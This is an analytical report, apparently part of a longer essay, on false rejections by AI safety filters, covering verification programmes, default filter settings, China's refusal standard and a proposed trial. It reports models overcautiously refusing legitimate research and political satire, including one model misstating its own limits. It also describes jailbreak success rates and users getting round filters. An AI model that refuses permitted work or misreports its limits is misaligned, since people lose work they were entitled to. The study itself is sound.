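Some of these refusals may have come from Anthropic's filters rather than the models, because the company's usage-policy filter blocked the requests to Opus in an earlier run. The rates also varied between tests. Opus refused 18 of 100 harmless sequences in a separate test on a subset of 200, but only 24 of all 362 in the larger test.

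Ali and colleagues' own filter refused none of 288 legitimate gene-editing plans. By the formula used for the robot arm, the upper bound on its false-rejection rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/288), or 1.03%. But all 288 plans come from three templates, and 280 of them differ only in the gene name. If they are counted as three independent plans, the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Ali and colleagues publish both figures, and the gap between them is a reason for caution about any test set made by varying a few examples.

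The zero also excludes plans that the filter holds for human review. In one of the paper's examples, the filter flags a plan to switch off TP53, a tumour-suppressing gene, although cancer researchers do this routinely. In a small comparison, Opus did worse on a plan to switch off the same gene, refusing it outright. It also refused one of the other four legitimate plans.

### Checking who the user is

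Anyone can type "I'm authorised", so the claim is weak evidence. Providers can get better evidence by checking a user's identity and work in advance, and can then loosen the filters for that account.

An invented example shows why relaxing a cyber filter for verified users should help. Suppose the filter catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate ones. If 10% of all security-related requests are hostile, about 68% of the filter's rejections are correct. If only 0.1% of verified users' requests are hostile, under 2% of the rejections they receive are correct.

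Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID or company registration, a description of the work, secure logins | 2 days |
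| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | The above, plus proof of such work and background checks on staff | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The above, plus why the lower tier isn't enough; the US government takes part in the review | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | ID and a physical security key for individuals; details of the security work for organisations | Not stated |
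| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Details of the organisation and its security work | Not stated |

As proof for Red Team Access, an organisation can submit an industry accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, or a combination of staff certificates and redacted test reports. Anthropic limits that tier to 75 users per organisation and the highest tier to 25. If an organisation that manages access through the developer console exceeds its limit, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit.

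Applicants also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse, except for some organisations that are already exempt. An outside company, Persona, collects the ID and any selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds these images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

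Waiting times have changed along with the programme. In July 2026, Anthropic promised a decision within two business days in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. The October edition of *Cyber Verification Program*, which introduced the three tiers, raised the target to seven. By December the target was back to two days for Defense Access, but Red Team reviews were taking more than two weeks because of high demand.

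At OpenAI, approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak and the user switches it on. Users with Blue approval then get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval, which individuals can't apply for.

#### Who gets left out

Verification can itself wrongly reject people. OpenAI admits that it removed some individual users' access because of a technical error in its process, and that they then had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a corporate security researcher reports that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI kept refusing even though the ID check had succeeded. One post can't show how often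 the two companies reach different decisions about the same person.

Other people never apply for verification. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for weaknesses in his own service. Claude found one, but a safeguard interrupted the repair. He objected to the wait, the ID check and the loss of data-retention exemptions, and fixed the problem with an openly available model instead. Anthropic says that ordinary secure development doesn't require verification, but his experience suggests that the safeguards don't reliably distinguish it from work that does. An attacker could have switched models just as easily, which limits what the safeguard achieved.

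Biologists gain nothing from Anthropic's programme, which leaves the company's biology filters unchanged at every tier.

#### Does verification reduce false rejections?

Verification very probably reduces rejections for some users, because Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately relax their safeguards for users they approve. Anthropic promises "fewer interruptions" and OpenAI "reduced refusals", but the size of the reduction is unknown because neither company's guide gives a false-rejection rate for verified users, before or after approval. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on work that their tier allows. OpenAI says that refusals by the model can continue, as can separate system messages that block or reroute a request.

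A fair test would send the same legitimate requests from verified and unverified accounts and compare the rejection rates. Comparing the two groups' ordinary traffic would be misleading because verified professionals ask riskier questions. Their rejection rate could be higher than the average user's even if verification had halved it.

Once security professionals move to a looser filter, the remaining traffic contains fewer requests that look like attacks. The false-rejection rate for everyone else can then fall even if their filter hasn't improved.

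### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

In the competition study, the organisers had authorised the work, so nobody needed to guess whether a student was legitimate. Providers usually don't have that information, and sometimes even an investigation can't determine whether a user is legitimate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. It includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic closed their accounts but said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

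Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic accepts that such work can contribute to vaccines and treatments. It was particularly concerned because the project had links to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The request had also come through a platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions.

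Whether this was a false rejection depends on the definition. The rejection was correct based on the request's content, which Anthropic wants its filter to stop, and under the company's access rules, since the users weren't supposed to have Claude at all. Nobody outside the project can be sure whether it was correct based on what the scientists meant to do with the results. A civilian vaccine laboratory could have submitted much the same application, and a filter that reads only the text would have blocked it too.

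In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over weeks to plan work on bird flu. According to Singh, the filters kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher continued with weaker ones. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature or help someone create one. Even thousands of messages may not show which one a person intends.

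This uncertainty limits how well anyone can measure false rejections in biology. Suppose reviewers check a sample of 100 rejected requests and find 20 clearly harmless, 10 clearly harmful and 70 that could be either. The filter's precision is then between 10% and 80%, and only information about the users, rather than a larger sample, could narrow that range.

The published counts also don't establish how common the problem is. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. That figure counts projects rather than requests, and some may have been entirely legitimate.

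Closing an account is much harsher than rejecting a request, because the user loses access for every purpose. It may also deter honest people more than determined ones. The operator behind the chikungunya request later regained access by using new identities. A scientist whom Anthropic had banned by mistake would probably be reluctant to try that.

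## Which filters are on by default, and when that is justified

Verified access helps only the people who apply for it. Everyone else gets the filters that the provider switched on, unless the developer of their app changed the settings. Microsoft's cloud service blocks several kinds of content by default, while Google leaves its adjustable filters off until a developer turns them on.

Neither company's documentation gives an error rate for these filters, so the case for either default depends on argument and on evidence about other filters.

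### What Microsoft and Google switch on

Microsoft applies default filters to all the OpenAI models it offers through its cloud, Azure, except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text, the filters check prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and grade what they find as safe, low, medium or high. They block anything graded medium or high. Another filter looks for jailbreaks in the prompt, and two more look for copied text and code in the answer. Image models get further checks, including one for depictions of public figures. Microsoft's stated reason for the defaults is that they provide "a responsible experience".

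Developers can change the severity threshold themselves, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to make it label content without blocking it.

Google's *Safety settings* describes five adjustable filters for developers who use the Gemini models directly, covering harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. All five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though any developer can turn them on. Google justifies this default by citing "the model's inherent safety".

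Google also has protections that nobody can turn off, though its guides describe them differently. *Safety settings* gives child safety as an example. *Understand and configure safety settings* adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google's cloud service for businesses, Vertex AI, lists child sexual abuse material and personal data.

| Service | On by default | Adjustable filters | Who can turn the adjustable filters off |
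|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, jailbreaks, copied text and code | On, at medium severity for the first four | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Gemini API | Fixed protections against severe harms | Off since Gemini 2.5 | Already off |
| Vertex AI | Fixed filters for child abuse material and personal data | Off since Gemini 2.5 | Already off |

Google's default used to be closer to Microsoft's. An older version of Google's guide gives the default as "Block some", which blocks content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. A later version gives "Block none" for newer stable models. Google loosened its default in steps, explaining that the models themselves had become safe enough, not that attacks had become rarer.

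#### What the settings do in practice

Azure's thresholds apply to the severity of content, while the Gemini API's apply to the probability that it is unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes something worse. On Vertex AI, requests sent through the API are filtered by both probability and severity by default, but settings chosen in the web console use only probability.

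Some of Microsoft's definitions would make even a perfectly accurate filter reject legitimate requests. Its medium level for violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it, while its safe level includes violent terms used in education and history, so a teacher's request about the Holocaust could fit either. The medium level for self-harm includes personal experiences of suicidal thoughts, so the default can block someone describing their own distress. The developer decides whether that person then sees a helpline number or a bare error message.

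Microsoft trained and tested these four text filters in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. The filters also make mistakes in those eight languages. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that Azure blocked a French instruction to ask users whether they prefer formal or informal address. The filter had graded the instruction as medium-severity sexual content. One report isn't enough to tell how often such mistakes happen.

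Developers can also set the filters wrongly. In a table in one of its guides, Microsoft labels the "Low" setting the least restrictive, although it flags everything of low severity and above and so rejects the most. A developer who trusted the label and wanted fewer false rejections would get more. According to the guide, a custom set of filters for an agent also completely replaces the underlying model's set. Azure won't scan tool calls unless the developer adds checks for them.

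According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without filtering and adds an error message to the response. If a flood of hostile requests slowed the filter, its rejection rate could fall as attacks increased. Microsoft doesn't report how often Azure skips the filter. Anthropic's fallbacks, by contrast, turn into refusals under load.

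On Vertex AI, Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released. Those filters therefore don't become stricter for legitimate users during a wave of attacks, unless the developer changes the threshold or moves to a newer model. They also don't get better at catching the new attacks.

### China's limits on refusing too little and too much

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, limits both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals by generative AI services offered to the public. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" content, and must answer all others (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

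The test uses two collections of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must answer. The assessor draws at least 300 from each and checks the responses by hand. To pass, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second. The standard calls for monthly updates to both collections.

The 5% limit applies to questions the model must answer, which cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, history and national heroes, with at least 20 on each. These questions resemble XSTest more than everyday requests, so the limit isn't a false-rejection rate for ordinary traffic.

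With 300 questions, a model can refuse 15 and still pass. A model whose true refusal rate is 7% would pass about one time in ten, and one with a rate of exactly 5% would pass a little more than half the time. A provider that writes its own questions could also make passing easier by choosing clear-cut ones. The test is in an appendix marked "for Reference". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are.

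The standard deals with attacks separately. It requires providers to monitor inputs for attacks, and the assessor checks that they have a monitoring system, logs and a way to detect attacks. It sets no minimum catch rate for jailbreaks, so a model could refuse 95% of plainly worded prohibited questions, pass the test and still answer most of them after a jailbreak.

The Standardization Administration of China also requires providers to check users' inputs with keywords, classifiers or other means. Providers must announce a rule for suspending service to anyone who enters prohibited content repeatedly or a certain number of times in a day. The opening section described this kind of account limit, but here the state requires it.

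Under the standard, the provider decides how many flagged inputs lead to suspension. Suppose a provider suspends users at the third flagged input in a day, and its input filter wrongly flags 5% of permitted questions on sensitive subjects. A history teacher who asks 40 such questions in a day would have about a 32% chance of suspension, if the errors are independent. The 5% limit applies to the model's own refusals, so it wouldn't prevent such a suspension.

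### Whose rule makes a rejection false

The Chinese standard requires the must-refuse questions to cover harm to the "national image," among other risks. Elsewhere, the same content might be ordinary political criticism. The false-rejection rate therefore depends on who decides which requests are legitimate.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten jurisdictions. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

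The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. It had also switched off the Google and Microsoft filters, so the models themselves made these refusals. Adding filters could only have blocked more requests.

The Board applies international human rights law, under which all of these requests were legitimate, so 34% is a false-refusal rate. A government that bans such criticism would read the same 34% as the share of violations the models stopped, and would consider it too low. If every request broke the local law, each additional refusal would improve compliance with that law but count as another false refusal by the Board's standard.

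The study doesn't establish that the laws caused the refusals. Some models mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king, but the Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour aren't reliable. A model might also refuse because a flyer could endanger protesters. Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Models refused requests for opinions at the same rate for both groups, 41%, and refused more than 90% of requests for violent content about either.

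The inconsistency may be as much of a problem for users as the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none of the five against Xi Jinping, and at one point claimed that it couldn't criticise any political leader. The Oversight Board recommends telling users when a legal restriction or a company policy has affected an answer, and which one. Default filters need similar notices, because users can't object to a rule they don't know exists. Azure tells developers which category triggered a block, but Vertex AI can give the reason as just "other" or "unspecified".

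### When a filter is worth its cost

Once a provider has decided which requests count as violations, it can compare the harm a filter prevents with the cost of its mistakes. Let H be the harm averted by blocking one violation, C the cost of one false rejection and K the cost of running the filter on one request. With p, T and F as before, the filter is worth having if

pTH > (1 − p)FC + K

The left side is the average harm averted per request, and the right side is the average cost. If K is small enough to ignore, the condition becomes

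H / C > (1 − p)F / (pT)

The right side is now the break-even ratio, the number of times worse a violation must be than a false rejection.

| Hostile share p | False-rejection rate F | Break-even at T = 95% | Break-even at T = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 53 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5,300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 53 | 100 |

If a false rejection costs a user one dollar's worth of time, blocking a violation must avert at least $53 of harm to justify filtering in the top row, and at least $5,300 in the second. Help with a biological weapon would almost certainly cause more harm than either amount. An insult in a private draft of a novel would probably cause less than $53 of harm.

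Rising adversarial pressure can strengthen or weaken the case for having a filter on by default. When attackers adapt and the catch rate falls from 95% to 50%, the break-even ratio nearly doubles, making the filter harder to justify. The ratio falls when attacks become more common. If the hostile share rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 while the catch rate fell to 50%, the filter would be much easier to justify, even though it would miss ten times as large a share of the attacks.

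#### Persistence reduces the harm averted

H is easy to overestimate because a blocked attacker can try again. Suppose a filter has an independent 95% chance of blocking each attempt, and each attacker tries up to 20 times, stopping after a success. The filter stops an attacker only if all 20 attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It blocks about 12 attempts per attacker on average. The harm averted per blocked attempt is therefore 0.36 / 12, or about 3%, of the harm a successful attack would do.

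In the top row of the table, a successful attack would therefore have to be about 1,800 times as bad as a false rejection, rather than 53. The logged catch rate would still be 95% throughout. Repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than independent ones would have, so 1,800 is probably too high. Even so, a provider should count how many attackers the filter stops rather than how many attempts it blocks.

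A blocked attacker may also get equally good help from another model. If nine in ten do, H falls to a tenth of its value and the break-even ratio rises tenfold. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon bypass suggest that attackers can get such help elsewhere.

#### How good is the argument from the model's own safety?

The formula can also account for Google's reason for leaving its filters off. A filter averts harm only if the model would otherwise have answered. If a model handles 96% of violations safely by itself and the filter catches 95% of the remaining 4%, the break-even ratio in the top row rises from 53 to about 1,300, which makes an additional filter much harder to justify.

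That argument is reasonable for plainly worded requests but weaker for jailbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet let through 86% of automated jailbreaks, and Anthropic's 2025 filters stopped about 95% of those, which puts the break-even ratio at only about 61. Newer models resist jailbreaks better, and Google's fixed protections presumably stop some of the worst requests. But Google's adjustable jailbreak filter is also off by default, and its documentation gives no figures showing that the models are safe enough without it.

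The formula treats a thousand small burdens on a thousand people as equal to one large burden on one person, even though false rejections may fall mostly on a few biologists or security workers. Estimates of H for a catastrophe can also differ by factors of thousands, in which case the formula mainly shows what people disagree about. With a hostile share of 1 in 100,000 and F at 0.05%, people who estimate H at 10 times C and at a million times C will reach opposite conclusions, even with better measurements of the filter.

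### Who benefits from a broad default

The best reason to have filters on by default is that many developers will never configure them. A small company that builds a customer-service chatbot on Azure gets a jailbreak filter even if it doesn't know the filter exists. On Gemini, the same company doesn't get one unless it turns one on. Google advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it, so a company that follows this advice will probably leave the filters off.

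Having a filter on every app matters most when the harm can spread beyond the app. If a thousand apps use the same model and ten have no filter, someone looking for instructions for a weapon only needs to find one of the ten, so the filters on the other 990 achieve little. An abusive reply to a customer, by contrast, mainly harms that customer and the shop, so the 990 filtered apps benefit even if the other ten have no filter.

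This suggests different defaults for different harms. For dangerous knowledge, a provider has good reason to filter every request and not let developers opt out. For insults or explicit fiction, the developer usually knows the audience better than the provider. A filter that makes sense for a children's homework app could ruin a tool for crime novelists.

The argument for universal coverage applies only to the provider's own customers, though. Legitimate users and attackers can both switch to models without filters, as the engineer did when he finished his repair with an open model. The number of people who leave because of false rejections is unknown, but it probably depends on how good the alternatives are. If a provider's model is much better than the alternatives, filtering it can prevent more harm, but legitimate users also lose more when it rejects them.

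Users who leave also distort the provider's figures. If biologists stop asking about biology after being rejected, the filter's false-rejection rate falls even though the filter hasn't improved, because the rate doesn't count the requests they no longer send.

### Alternatives to blocking every flagged request

A provider can make mistakes less harmful without lowering the catch rate. Fallback to a weaker model, which is on by default in Claude's apps, does this by reducing C. If the weaker model's answer is useful enough to cut C by four fifths, the break-even ratio falls from 5,300 to about 1,050 at F = 5% and a hostile share of 1 in 100,000.

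Passing flagged requests to a weaker model helps only if that model is also less useful to attackers. That is plausible for advanced biology, where the danger comes from the newest model's abilities. It doesn't work for every kind of request. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

Warnings inconvenience legitimate users even less, but they protect only people who want protection. A developer who sees that an answer might be abusive can withhold it, but someone asking for malware will ignore the warning. Microsoft says that Azure models can be set to label flagged content without blocking it, but agents cannot. This is unfortunate because a label could prompt a person to review an agent's action before it runs.

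Restricting filters to a few severe harms affects fewer people, but most of the remaining false rejections fall on those who work on the restricted subjects. Suppose a broad filter wrongly rejects 1% of everyone's legitimate requests, while a narrow one wrongly rejects 5% of biologists' legitimate requests and none of anyone else's. If biologists send 1% of legitimate requests, the narrow filter lowers the overall rate of false rejections from 1% to 0.05% but raises the biologists' rate from 1% to 5%. A narrow default therefore works best together with verified access. Besides its cyber programme, Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research.

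An opt-out without checks suits filters that protect the user or the developer. A novelist who turns off the violence filter, for example, poses little risk to others. When a filter protects third parties, an unchecked opt-out mostly defeats its purpose, because attackers will use it too. Microsoft requires approval in both cases, which seems too strict for the novelist. Google doesn't require approval to turn off either kind of adjustable filter, which is easier to defend as long as its fixed protections cover the worst harms.

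On this evidence, the easiest default to justify is a narrow filter for severe harms that has a low false-rejection rate and falls back to a weaker model where that model is safe. The case for blocking medium-severity hate or violence in every application is much weaker. Blocking it might still be right for services open to the public, but Microsoft would have to publish T and F for different kinds of application to show this.

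### A trial of filters on by default

A provider could collect most of the missing evidence. In their governance simulation, de Curtò and de Zarzà did not compare results with the filter on and off when attacks were rare, so a trial should begin with that comparison.

The filter would first run in shadow mode, scoring live requests for a few weeks without blocking any. Reviewers would judge all the flagged requests, or a random sample if there were too many, and a random sample of the rest. Their judgments would give estimates of p, T and F before the filter starts blocking. The sample of unflagged requests would have to be large because violations among them are rare, and red-teaming could supplement it.

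Azure and Vertex AI both have settings that would let developers measure false rejections before accepting the filter. Azure has a mode that only labels content, but developers need Microsoft's approval to use it. Vertex AI's "Block none" setting returns scores without blocking, but Google doesn't offer it to all users. Vertex AI's default setting, "Off", returns no scores.

The provider should then assign accounts at random to groups, one with the filter off and others with blocking, fallback or warnings. It should assign whole accounts, not single requests, because people retry rejected requests, and a retry without the filter would hide the filter's effect. For apps with many users, it would have to assign the whole app. Filters against catastrophic harms should stay on in every group, so for those the trial could compare only different thresholds, or fallback with blocking.

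The trial should also count how many users rephrase, give up or leave, because these are the best available measures of C. Reviewers shouldn't know which group a request came from. They should label disputed requests under more than one rule, such as the provider's policy and the law where the user lives, to show how much the error rate depends on the rule used.

F should be measured separately for the groups most at risk. Each group would need about 47,000 legitimate requests to give an 80% chance of detecting an increase in F from 0.05% to 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the requests are independent. If each user sends 50 requests, and errors on the same user's requests have a correlation of 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, to about 280,000.

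The trial can be much smaller for people whose requests are often wrongly rejected. Detecting an increase in the false-rejection rate from 5% to 10% takes only about 430 independent requests per group. A provider could therefore recruit security workers, biologists and speakers of less common languages, and learn more about how filters affect them from a few thousand of their requests than from a very large sample of average users' requests.

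Finally, red-teamers with separate accounts could add attacks, increasing first the number of attackers, then the strength of each attack, and then the number of attempts. The provider would know which requests were theirs and could leave them out of the false-rejection rate. The filter would stay unchanged in half of the groups, while in the other half the safety team would respond as it normally does, by lowering thresholds, retraining or restricting accounts.

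The effect of that response is the change in F where the team responded, minus the change where the filter stayed the same. Suppose F rises from 0.05% to 0.12% in the first half and from 0.05% to 0.06% in the second, perhaps because people's questions changed. The response to the attacks then added 0.06 percentage points. Without the subtraction, a rise in F caused by chemistry exam season could be mistaken for the effect of an attack.

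The provider should keep measuring F after the red-teamers stop. If F returns to its old level, legitimate users were affected only temporarily, but if the stricter settings remain, the attack has left everyone with a stricter default.
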